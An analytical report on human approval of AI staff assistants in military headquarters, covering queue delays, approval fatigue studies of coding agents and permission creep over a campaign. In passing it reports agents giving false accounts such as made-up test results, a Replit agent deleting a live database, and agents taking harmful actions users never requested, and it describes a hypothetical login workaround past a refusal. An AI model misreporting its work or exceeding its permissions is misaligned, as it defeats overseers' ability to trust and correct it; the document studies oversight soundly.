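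Three minutes is a short wait for one order, but items can arrive while the officer is still reading the last one. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of the result. The simplest model needs several assumptions:

- One officer reviews items in the order they arrive and does nothing else.
- Items arrive independently, at random moments.
- Review times vary randomly (exponentially, in the standard model) around an average of three minutes.
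- Nobody withdraws an item, and the pattern continues for a long time.

Let *μ* be the number of items the officer can clear in an hour, here 20, and *λ* the average number that arrive. As long as *λ* is smaller than *μ*, the mean time from an item's arrival to its clearance, in hours, is:

*T* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

| Items arriving per hour | Mean time to clearance, one officer | Mean time to clearance, two officers |
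|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 25 | No average; the backlog grows by 5 items an hour | 4.9 minutes |

At 19 items an hour the officer is fast enough to clear everything, yet the average item takes an hour to get through. Random arrivals bunch together, and the officer can't use idle time from a quiet spell to catch up during a busy one. With so little spare capacity, each bunch takes a long time to clear, and the next often arrives before the officer has finished.

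These are long-run averages. If a shift begins with an empty queue and receives 19 items an hour, waits won't reach an hour by morning, because they take days to build up to the average. In practice, a sudden burst is more likely to cause trouble. If an artillery strike produces 40 items in an hour, the officer ends that hour 20 items behind and needs two more hours to catch up, even if arrivals drop to ten an hour.

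Faster drafting doesn't fill the approval queue by itself, because the number of problems depends on events, such as a bridge going down, rather than on how quickly the assistant writes. Henley reports that in the second sprint, two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems. An officer can clear at most 20 plans an hour, so one officer could just about approve a single plan for each problem. At that limit, though, the queue has no stable average length.

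More items arrive for approval when an assistant scans live data and raises items without being asked, as the Pentagon intends Agent Network's agents to do. The drones at Fort Polk generated about 104 spot reports an hour. If each had required a three-minute approval, the brigade would have needed at least six officers approving them around the clock.

In other work, approval hardly affects the pace. Glassman, the Pentagon research official, described a team that had too few people to write a report to Congress. He told them to use GenAI.mil, and about a week later they produced what they called their best report in five years (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Skipping a final approval of an hour or two would have saved them little time.

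### Whether review can keep up

The right-hand column of the queue table seriously weakens the claim that review can't go faster. When 25 items arrive each hour, one officer falls further behind all night, while two officers sharing the queue clear the average item in about five minutes. An operations officer who takes items only when the queue grows past a set length would also prevent much of the delay, so the second officer doesn't need to review full-time.

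The second officer needs the authority to release the items, which may be hard to arrange at 0200. A larger command post is also easier for an enemy to find. But a commander can weigh these drawbacks of adding a reviewer against the drawbacks of sending items unread.

Reordering the queue takes even fewer resources. Suppose that two of the 19 items arriving each hour are urgent, and the officer always takes them next after finishing the current item. In the same model, the mean time to clearance for urgent items falls from 60 minutes to about six, while the mean for the other 17 rises to about 66. In the bridge example, the rerouting order would reach the officer in time, and the reports that aren't needed until breakfast would wait longer.

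Samuel Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, would leave automated decisions about which items are urgent to older programs that follow rules people have written. In *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), he reasons that such rules leave at least some traceable accountability when a machine takes on part of the decision. A rule might move an item to the front of the queue if it concerns a unit that will reach a hazard within the hour. A language model that labeled its own items could mark them all urgent, which would put the queue back in its original order.

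A headquarters can also decide which drafts need review by looking at the conditions in which the software works well. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a 2020 test by the Pentagon's Joint AI Center of software that spots intruders on bases' camera feeds. The software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but did far worse at dawn and dusk. The center advised that bases could halve their security staff by day and by night, but should use as many guards as possible at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather, and perhaps switch the software off at those times. A division that wanted to review fewer route changes would need similar test results for its assistant, showing, for example, that it handles main roads well and farm tracks badly.

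The officer could also read faster. If the average review took 90 seconds, one person could clear 40 items an hour, and with 25 arriving an hour, the average delay would be four minutes. Better approval screens might make some of that speedup possible, but past some point faster reading means less careful reading.

Canter's experience suggests that delays can come from misrouted tasks rather than from approval, which this argument assumes is the slow step. He describes a Pentagon task to merge several streams of operational and intelligence reporting, which was weeks overdue when it reached his desk. Offices had misassigned it several times, and it had sat unread for days at each one. Canter thinks AI would consistently beat people at deciding which office should get a task. Using it for that would have saved weeks without letting software send out the finished work.

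Coordination between offices slows operational headquarters too. A scholar writing for American University (2025) wrote that their growth had produced a "coordination nightmare." According to *The Machine Staff*, every new specialty, such as cyber or space, adds another interface that the staff must reconcile with all the others. If each pair of sections has to agree, four sections need six agreements and eight sections need 28.

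In the bridge example, reading the new order takes three minutes, but finding out whether another unit can give up the road from 0300 to 0500 might take 20. An assistant that sends the order immediately skips both steps. Even if skipping the three-minute reading is justified, skipping the 20-minute check may not be safe. The headquarters might do better to let the assistant send a message asking whether each unit still needs the road. That message is easy to correct, and the assistant can send it to four units at once while the officer reads the draft order.

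Canter proposes much the same for Pentagon work, where several agents would examine a task, scope the analysis and alert the affected offices in parallel. He also warns that a staff falls out of sync when some teams automate and others don't. If the operations section starts producing 25 route changes an hour, the queue may move to the military police, who still assign their crossroads by telephone.

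### When waiting costs more than a mistake

The fourth premise compares two costs. Let *p* be the chance that an item is wrong, *c* the share of wrong items that review would catch, *H* the harm a wrong item does, and *D* the cost of delaying a correct one. Leaving out complications, sending without approval pays when:

(1 − *p*)*D* > *pcH*

If the assistant is wrong 3% of the time (*p*) and review catches 80% of its errors (*c*), sending without approval is better as long as a wrong item does less than about 40 times as much harm as the delay. If the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, the limit falls to five times. The 3% is based on the best tool's score from Nellis, and the 80% is invented. If *c* is close to zero, approval adds delay but catches almost no errors, so poor review strengthens the case for sending.

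The rerouting order needs quick approval more than it needs an exemption from approval. It looks like the proponents' best example because a convoy that reaches a missing bridge can't wait. But if the convoy is still an hour from the river, a ten-minute wait does very little harm, as long as there is still a turning before the bridge. Delay becomes much more harmful once the trucks pass the last turning. A wrong order could do serious harm from the start, by sending heavy trucks over a culvert that can't carry them or into another unit's column.

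If nobody answers and the trucks are ten minutes from the last turning, the assistant could send one prepared message telling the convoy to halt short of the river, if the commander has agreed to this in advance. A halt is easier to undo than a new route, and it gives the staff time to find an officer. It isn't always safe, because parked trucks are an easy target, and on some roads the commander would rather accept the risk of an unchecked detour. That decision depends on the terrain and the enemy, so the commander should make it before the shift starts.

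By contrast, a routine report of the division's fuel stocks at 0600 gives almost no reason to hurry when judged by itself, because a delay of 12 minutes hardly matters to anyone. An error usually matters little too, because the next report corrects it, though it does matter to a brigade that cancels a fuel delivery because of a wrong figure.

Approving the fuel report does, however, delay everything else in the queue. When 19 items arrive each hour, removing one of them cuts the mean clearance time for the rest from 60 minutes to 30. If ordinary software can check the fuel figures against the stock records, the officer's three-minute review adds little protection and considerably delays the convoy order behind it. The best candidates for the send tier may therefore be routine items that nobody needs in a hurry. The argument proponents usually make favors urgent, dangerous items, where a mistake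 does the most harm.

### Supervising instead of approving

Scale AI's paper makes the fullest case for moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop," though the company sells such systems and would profit from wider permissions. The strongest evidence comes from air defense weapons. Once crews activate them, Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx detect and engage incoming threats faster than any human chain of command could act. More reviewers and better sorting don't help when a person doesn't have time to read even one line.

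Few staff products have deadlines measured in seconds, but sensor requests sometimes do. A drone has to look where the enemy vehicle is now, so an approval that arrives after 12 minutes may be useless. Automatic sensor tasking is therefore one of Scale AI's stronger proposals, and the sample policy for the bridge already allows a small version of it.

Other parts of the case are weaker. The company complains that a theater-level plan can take up to two years to write and that small adjustments can take months. Those are delays in analysis and drafting, and faster drafting would cut them even if a general then took a week to approve the result. In their shorter statement, Tadross and Jonker call it a "fatal bottleneck" to have commanders manually review every data packet. The stage tier does not require this, since an assistant could read ten thousand sensor reports unsupervised and stage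 a single order based on them for approval.

Scale AI also uses "on the loop" in two senses. Early in the paper, a commander on the loop still decides, but on whole courses of action instead of single steps. Later, people on the loop supervise and set limits without approving every action in real time. The first sense fits the stage tier if the officer can see the exact orders in each course of action, while the second describes the send tier.

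The company would keep a direct human decision for individual targeting, fighting in cities and steps that could escalate a war, even where this slows operations. It says high autonomy may be justified for effects that are "time-critical, tightly-bounded, or largely-reversible." The rerouting order is time-critical but hard to reverse, so whether it qualifies depends on whether one condition is enough or all three must hold. Another paper from Scale AI refers to experienced staff "on or in the loop," without specifying which.

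An article in Small Wars Journal goes much further. It predicts that in a war between armies that both have artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do almost any mental work a person can, the side that pauses for human intervention will lose at once. If that is right, neither army could keep an approval gate without losing. But the prediction assumes that the faster side's decisions are good ones, and an army gains nothing by sending its convoys to the wrong river faster. The prediction also concerns a kind of AI that the article itself treats as a future development.

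In the War on the Rocks commentary *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Maj. Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, argues that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates. His argument starts from a broken radio link rather than a full queue. Military doctrine expects a subordinate who has lost contact to keep acting on the commander's intent, the stated purpose of the operation. If the link between a forward unit and its division fails, nobody at division can approve anything, so an assistant limited to staging stops being useful to the unit.

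His comparison raises the fair question of why a capable assistant should face a stricter rule than captains, who send hundreds of messages without their commanders reading them first. Nichols partly answers it by noting that a commander can retrain, relieve or punish a captain, but an agent has no career to lose, so the commander carries all of the responsibility. Agents that share a model can also fail together. Twenty copies of one assistant might misread twenty bridge reports in the same way on the same night, which twenty captains would be unlikely to do.

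Nichols bases his confidence on dozens of agents that he runs on his home computers as a hobby. They look for underpriced AI hardware, and when they fail he loses his own money. He concedes that this doesn't carry over to combat. He proposes a trial in which about six officers each command a unit of agents for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force. They would record every task the agents issued and every time a person intervened.

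That trial would help to test the fourth premise, because the records could show how often human intervention prevented harm and how often it only caused delay. But a forward unit usually has its own officers, so the simplest answer to a broken link is often to let one of them approve what the assistant stages.

### What experienced officers add

*The Machine Staff* accepts that software now does much of the work staffs were built to do. It proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and keeping most of the staff who coordinate it and are accountable for it. The largest cuts would be among people who collect data and assemble briefings, and the smallest among those with enough experience to challenge a plan.

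Its reading of Nellis supports this division of labor. The software was faster, but experienced operators still had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of its plans unworkable. An officer who has moved convoys for ten years may recognize a road that looks fine on the map but floods every spring. A clerk with the same three minutes to approve the plan probably wouldn't. The value of *c* in the comparison of costs therefore depends heavily on who is reviewing.

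This makes staff cuts risky. AI appeals to commanders partly because it allows a smaller headquarters, which needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to locate. But if a division removes its second approver, 25 items an hour again creates a backlog that never clears, and the backlog then looks like evidence that the assistant should send items by itself. Cutting the same number of people from data collection would not affect the queue. The commentary also warns that a staff that forgets how to plan without software would be unable to plan when the network fails. It recommends that the Pentagon test different staff designs at one headquarters.

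The hardest problem for proponents is that a real enemy would set out decoys, imitate friendly signals and cut links, whereas the Nellis tools had clean data. A headquarters without enough skilled people might then process false information quickly. Combat makes delay more harmful, which favors sending, but it also raises the assistant's error rate. If that rate rose from 3% to 20%, sending an item unread would be justified only if a mistake would do no more than five times the harm of the delay, down from about 40 times. A commander who set the assistant's permissions after a successful exercise would be relying on an error rate too low for combat.

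## How human approval weakens under workload

The case for an approval gate depends on the share of wrong items the approver catches, which can fall during a single shift. The duty officer still approves every item but reads less of each one. The rules keep the assistant at the stage tier, but in practice it has moved closer to the send tier because human review limits it less.

The measurements of this problem come from civilian software, mostly from programmers who supervise coding agents. These agents edit files and run commands on the programmer's computer, and many ask permission before each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes changes to the company's own coding agent, traces approval fatigue to the number of times users have to click "approve." The term is a little misleading, because people read less for several reasons, most of which also affect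 a well-rested officer.

### Habit

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

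A habit formed during the session may explain the drop, but not why more than four in five testers approved the command near the start. They may have brought the habit from their own work, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the beginning.

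Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This rate alone doesn't show whether they review the prompts carefully, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% if 2% of the requests were faulty.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

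Almost half of the respondents (47.7%) believed that they read the requests carefully. The real share is probably lower, because people tend to overrate their own care and the respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media.

### Volume and deadlines

Some users switch approval prompts off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt, in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what would happen, and some involved both.

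Zhong and colleagues attribute the 80 cases to the volume of requests, since users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Their counts don't show how often approval fails, because someone who reads a prompt and refuses it has no incident to report. Inadequate user review was the least common of three overlapping causes. The models' mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and faults in the programs around the models to 218.

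Under the sample policy for the bridge, the duty officer couldn't switch the prompts off, because only the operations officer can widen a limit. But the duty officer could approve everything unread, which would have the same effect. If 240 items arrive in a 12-hour shift and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes the whole shift. Discipline might overcome a habit of approving items unread, but even a disciplined officer would have no time left to answer the telephone.

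Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. People took some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason, according to the company, is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

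A deadline can have the same effect on a single item. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." He would generate the code, test it and ship it if it worked. A duty officer can't test a convoy order that way, because the only full test is to carry it out.

In the survey, 70.1% of respondents said they watched an agent more closely when the work was important or risky. The rerouting order in the bridge example is both important and urgent, because the convoy is nearing the river. The survey can't show whether an officer would read the order more closely because of its importance or less closely because of its urgency.

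### Prompts that hide the consequences

A careful reader can still approve the wrong thing if the prompt shows a command without its effects. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt displayed a chain of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched for the result, and it included an option to stop asking about that editing command in future. A short command can reveal even less. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

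People who approve almost every command may still be willing to refuse. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. Plans may need correcting more often, and users may reject one because they prefer another approach. Still, a plan written in plain language is easier to disagree with than a line of code.

Staff products can resemble commands or plans. A request to change line 14 of the movement table to a new road at 0340 is like a command because it doesn't mention the unit already using that road. An order that explains the new route and lists the rejected alternatives is more like a plan.

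Adding explanation helps only up to a point, though. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. An officer who gets a page of reasons with every request may stop reading them.

### Trust after a run of good items

In the survey, 31.8% of respondents paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. It is reasonable to check a reliable assistant somewhat less, but a short run of good work is weak evidence of reliability. An assistant that gets 2% of its items wrong still has a 36% chance of producing 50 correct items in a row, if its mistakes are independent.

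An officer reviewing an assistant's work counts only the mistakes that somebody notices. Suppose the officer checks 100 items, of which two are wrong on average. An officer who catches 80% of mistakes has about a 20% chance of finding none, while one who catches 30% has about a 55% chance. The less careful officer is therefore more likely to conclude that the assistant is reliable, and may then check even less.

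The assistant's own reports may not correct this impression. Zhong and colleagues found that, in the public reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account, for example by making up test results, in another 11%.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code, published in February 2026, only partly support the earlier evidence suggesting that people supervise an agent less as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

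Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, a shift from level 5 toward level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Interruptions did not become rarer with experience, as they should have if users were simply overseeing the work less.

It is uncertain how much protection this gives, because not every interruption catches an error. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common (32%) was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, arguing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience,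 but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

Anthropic offers other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product also asks for approval by default, so new users start with that form of supervision. Programmers can test code and compare versions before releasing it, which makes software unusually easy to supervise.

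The company concludes that a rule requiring approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits." That may be right for its customers, since only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled appeared irreversible. In a headquarters, a much larger share of the work is sending items that people act on at once. An officer can stop an assistant halfway through comparing roads, but a message to the brigade takes effect as soon as it is sent, and an officer who steps in a minute later can only begin correcting it. The finding therefore supports relaxing supervision of reading and drafting more than it supports sending orders without approval.

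### Why asking more often can protect less

If each approval uses up some of the reviewer's attention, reviewing a harmless item leaves them more likely to err on a later, dangerous one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should never run. A program used fixed rules and a language model to give each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated human reviewer.

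The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity *C*. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. If *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far, reliability is:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at a load of 45 reviews and only 20% from 65 onward.

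A dangerous action can get through because the program never refers it to a human reviewer or because a tired reviewer approves it. Referring more actions makes the first failure rarer and the second more common, so the safest setting is somewhere between referring nothing and referring everything.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Let through if everything is referred |
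|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewer took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Unlike the simulated reviewer, real reviewers make mistakes from the start but can recover after a break. The percentages wouldn't carry over to a headquarters, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. The reasoning requires only that extra reviews reduce attention and that the program can identify risky items with some accuracy.

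Anthropic's evidence from real use is consistent with this. Claude Code's auto mode has a second model check risky actions, so the user gets far fewer approval prompts. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

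Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode removes prompts but also adds an automatic check, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but in an earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach it missed 17%. Anthropic warned at the time that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

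### An invented shift of 240 items

In an invented example, an assistant stages 240 items for a duty officer in one shift, and 2% of them are faulty, an average of 4.8 faults. A fresh officer catches 80% of the faults in the items they read, and a tired one catches 30%. A sorting program can pick out the riskiest tenth of the items, which contains three-quarters of the faults.

| Review | Items read | Faults caught | Faults let through |
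|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh officer reads everything | 240 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| A tired officer reads everything | 240 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| An officer reads only the riskiest tenth, with a fresh officer's care | 24 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Nobody reads anything | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

The riskiest 24 items contain 3.6 faults, of which the officer catches 2.9 and misses 0.7. The other 216 items go out unread with 1.2 faults, so 1.9 faults get through in total. Reading a tenth of the items therefore lets through a little over half as many faults as reading everything while tired. It also puts 216 items at the send tier, which should be written into the rules.

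Reading everything is still better if the officer can stay alert. The two methods break even at an average catch rate of 60%, which catches the same 2.9 of 4.8 faults. An officer who fades steadily from 80% to 30% over the shift averages 55% and misses 2.2 faults, slightly more than with selective reading. A single break might raise that average enough to make reading everything the better method.

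Selective reading also depends on how well the program sorts the items. It beats the tired officer only if the riskiest tenth contains more than 37.5% of the faults. If the program sorted no better than chance, that tenth would contain only 10% of them, and 4.4 faults would go out. The table also counts every fault equally, so a misspelled road name weighs as much as a bridge that can't carry the trucks. A program that sorted by possible harm would prevent more harm than the count suggests, unless the one disastrous item was among the 216 unread.

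The catch rates in Anthropic's experiment were much lower than the invented ones. At 5%, an officer who reads all 240 items lets through 4.6 faults. That is almost as many as the send tier would let through with no review, and the division would still have the stage tier's delay. Reading only the riskiest tenth at the early-session rate of 17% would still let 4.2 through. Giving the officer less to read helps much less when even a fresh officer misses most faults, whether from habit or because the screen doesn't show them.

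### What carries over to a headquarters

None of these studies involved watch officers, who run a headquarters' operations floor during a shift, so applying the results to them is an inference. Habit, deadlines and volume are not specific to programming, so they probably affect officers too, but it is harder to judge how strongly.

A trained watch officer has some advantages over a paid tester. The officer knows the units and the ground, and a mistake could injure people the officer has met. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider access. But the respondents were professionals too, and a third had still become less careful.

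Staff work may also produce fewer and larger items. A coding agent can ask for permission every few seconds, while an order to reroute a convoy is a short document that an officer can read and dispute. If officers treat staged orders the way programmers treat plans, they may reject far more than 3%. They are more likely to treat routine entries and reports the way programmers treat commands, particularly if these arrive as fast as the drone reports did at Fort Polk.

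Rank could make an officer's review more or less careful. An officer who releases an order in the commander's name is personally responsible for it and so has a reason to read it. But if a colonel has asked for a new route, a captain on the night shift may hesitate to reject what the assistant staged in response. The captain may also assume that a more senior officer has already checked it.

A second reviewer helps only by catching faults the first one misses. If two tired officers each catch 30% of the faults independently, together they catch 51%, and the number let through falls from 3.4 to 2.4. If both read the same screen and it leaves out a fact they need, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second review adds little. It could even do harm if each officer reads less because they believe the other is reading closely.

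Ordinary tiredness is probably worse in a headquarters. The testers answered prompts in a single coding session, whereas a division staff may work 12-hour shifts for weeks, often with broken sleep. The software studies didn't measure lack of sleep, so a wartime staff's rate may fall below even 5%.

The most serious difference between software and planning may be how long a mistake stays hidden. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that errors in software surface quickly because programs can check the output. Long-range planning has no correct answer to check against, and an early error affects every later step. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the public reports on coding agents that recorded when users noticed it. That share is probably too high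 for software as a whole, because people can't report harm they never discover.

Programmers can also repair much of the damage. Among the cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to recover from and another 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring files from a backup. A headquarters that sends fuel to the wrong brigade cannot reverse the delivery by restoring a backup.

In the bridge example, an officer who approves the wrong crossing time at 0209 may not discover the error until 0340, when two columns meet on the same road. If the second column is late, nobody finds out, and the officer counts the entry as one more that the assistant got right. A mistake in a fuel estimate might take three days to appear, by which time another shift has approved a dozen plans based on that estimate.

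## How permissions widen as operational tempo rises

Approval fatigue weakens the review that a written limit requires. The limit can also change, and the pressure to loosen it grows with operational tempo, the rate at which a force must decide and act. A rule that delays a headquarters by a few minutes in a quiet week can delay it by most of a night once the enemy starts attacking bridges. There seems to be no published record of how one headquarters' permissions changed over a campaign, so the evidence comes from civilian software and weapon systems.

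### Exceptions, standing approvals, staff cuts and borrowed accounts

A permission can widen through a temporary exception that nobody withdraws. For example, an operations officer might let the assistant stage convoy orders until engineers repair a crossing. After the repair, the exception stays because nobody is responsible for ending it. Giving the exception an expiry time avoids this, provided that software enforces it.

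The Pentagon has made exceptions easier at a much higher level. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the department's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a law imposes them. The strategy also calls for the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. The commentary describes many of the old barriers as overdue for removal, and the board does not decide who may edit a division's movement table. But if an assistant's permissions depend on test results, adopting a new model every few months, each within 30 days, leaves little time to repeat the tests.

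Standing approvals, which might cover a shift, a plan or a class of message, can widen a permission without any change to the written policy. An Anthropic employee gave Willison, a programmer and blogger, a civilian example. A user can tell Claude Tag, an assistant that works in team channels, to watch every bug report in a channel, propose a fix and alert the engineer who last worked on that code, and it will do so for the lifetime of the channel. The proposed fix is staged, but the alert is sent without anyone approving it individually. In a headquarters, an instruction like this could stay in force after the officer who gave it has moved to another post.

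A headquarters can also reassign reviewers without changing the software. If it sends one of its two reviewers to a brigade that has lost officers, the rule still requires approval of each item. If the remaining reviewer can't keep up, either that reviewer spends less time reading each item or somebody relaxes the rule.

Staff can also widen the assistant's permissions through workarounds. Suppose the tasking system refuses a drone request from the assistant's account at 0220. A sergeant could log the assistant in under the duty officer's account, and the request would go through. This example is hypothetical but plausible. Such a workaround is probably the most dangerous way to widen a permission, because it removes the protection of a separate account without changing the written policy.

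### Thirty days at an invented division

These changes can build on one another. In the example below, a division starts a campaign with its assistant at the draft tier, and each later change has a sensible reason.

| Day | What happens | What changes | Tier in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The commander wants people to make every change to live systems | Nothing | Draft |
| 4 | A bridge goes down at 0200, and a convoy nearly passes its last turning while a sergeant retypes the assistant's order | The operations officer lets the assistant stage convoy changes until engineers repair the crossing | Stage |
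| 9 | Engineers open a replacement bridge | Nobody ends the exception | Stage |
| 12 | A brigade loses several staff officers | The division sends it the second night reviewer | Stage, with one reviewer |
| 15 | Shelling closes roads, and 25 items an hour arrive for an officer who can clear 20 | The duty officer approves all changes to roads and times in the movement table until 0600 | Send for the table, stage for orders |
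| 18 | The shelling continues | Each new shift renews the approval at handover | Send for the table, stage for orders |
| 22 | Brigades complain that the table changes before the order explaining it arrives | The duty officer approves plans such as "reroute affected convoys," and the assistant issues the orders and messages | Send, after one click per plan |
| 26 | The tasking system rejects a drone request from the assistant's account | A sergeant logs the assistant in as the duty officer | Send, now including drone requests |
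| 28 | A road closes while the duty officer is on the telephone | The officer starts approving one plan at the beginning of the shift, to cover every closure that night | Send |
| 30 | A report names the wrong bridge | The assistant reroutes the convoy, changes the table, takes a drone off another job and messages the waiting brigade | Send |

On day 30, the mistaken report causes trucks and an aircraft to be moved before anyone has read it, whereas on day 1 it would only have led to a draft for somebody to delete.

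The assistant in this division now sends convoy orders that no one has read, although nobody decided that it should. The written policy still limits it to drafting, with one exception that should have ended on day 9. If the commander asked on day 30 whether people were still in control, the staff could truthfully answer that an officer approves every plan.

Some of the steps were improvements. Staging on day 4 saved typing and still required approval. The change on day 22 fixed a danger, because a brigade that sees a new road in the table without the order may guess at the reason. It is hard to identify the step that a careful officer should have refused. The best candidate may be day 12, which nobody would have seen as a decision about the assistant.

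People of progressively lower rank also widen the limits. The operations officer made the first exception, the duty officer gave the standing approvals, and a sergeant lent out the account. The sample policy for the bridge would have slowed this, because under it only the operations officer may widen a limit and each wider limit ends with the shift. But a tired operations officer might still approve the same request on the fourth night of shelling.

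A real division might stop widening permissions at day 15, or have its first bad order on day 16 and go back to typing orders by hand. The example shows only that each step, except perhaps the borrowed login, can happen without anyone being careless or disobedient.

### Remedies for approval fatigue that grant permission

Civilian designers have built several ways for agents to ask users for approval less often. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems and concluded that each method in commercial use either lets the agent do more without approval or relies on a correctly configured sandbox to keep the agent away from live systems.

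| Remedy | What the user stops approving | Products that offer it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval in a sandbox | Anything the agent does inside the boundary | Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot | Somebody has drawn the boundary too wide |
| Plan-level approval | The separate steps | Devin | The steps do something the plan didn't make clear |
| Session-wide approval | Later actions until the session ends | Copilot CLI, Cursor's Auto-Run mode | The situation changes during the session |
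| "Always allow" | Every later action of the same kind | Claude Code, Manus | A later action is riskier than the first one |

The survey reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, measured the drop in its own internal use. The figure doesn't show how many errors the removed prompts would have caught.

It would also mean less in a headquarters than it seems to. The closest equivalent to a sandbox there is the draft tier's private workspace, where nothing takes effect and few people would want a prompt for every edit. Orders, table changes and messages matter because they leave that workspace. To get its own 84%, a headquarters would have to treat some live system, perhaps the movement table, as part of the sandbox. That would move table changes from the stage tier to the send tier, though the records might show it as a configuration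 change.

A misplaced permission boundary has already caused damage in civilian software. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to a sandbox configuration that let the agent write to production resources during a development task. Most of Anthropic's engineering work on limiting agents now goes into enforced boundaries rather than prompts, but the company says that many of its most surprising security failures have also occurred in those boundaries.

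Plan-level approval is more attractive because people reject plans far more often than single commands. But an officer who approves "reroute affected convoys" still hasn't seen the forty crossing times.

The products also make it easier to widen a permission than to narrow it. In most of them, a boundary that can change during a session can only expand, which Wang and colleagues call "scope creep." They count only two systems that support any narrowing, Cursor and OpenClaw, although they add in an appendix that users can edit Claude Code's settings. Users rarely narrow permissions even when they can. Hardly any product shows users how far the permissions have grown since the session began, so the duty officer coming on shift on day 18 would have no screen showing what was added on days 4 and 15. Some designs, such as Manus with its isolated virtual machines, avoid this drift by fixing the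 boundary at startup, so users can't widen it halfway through a busy night.

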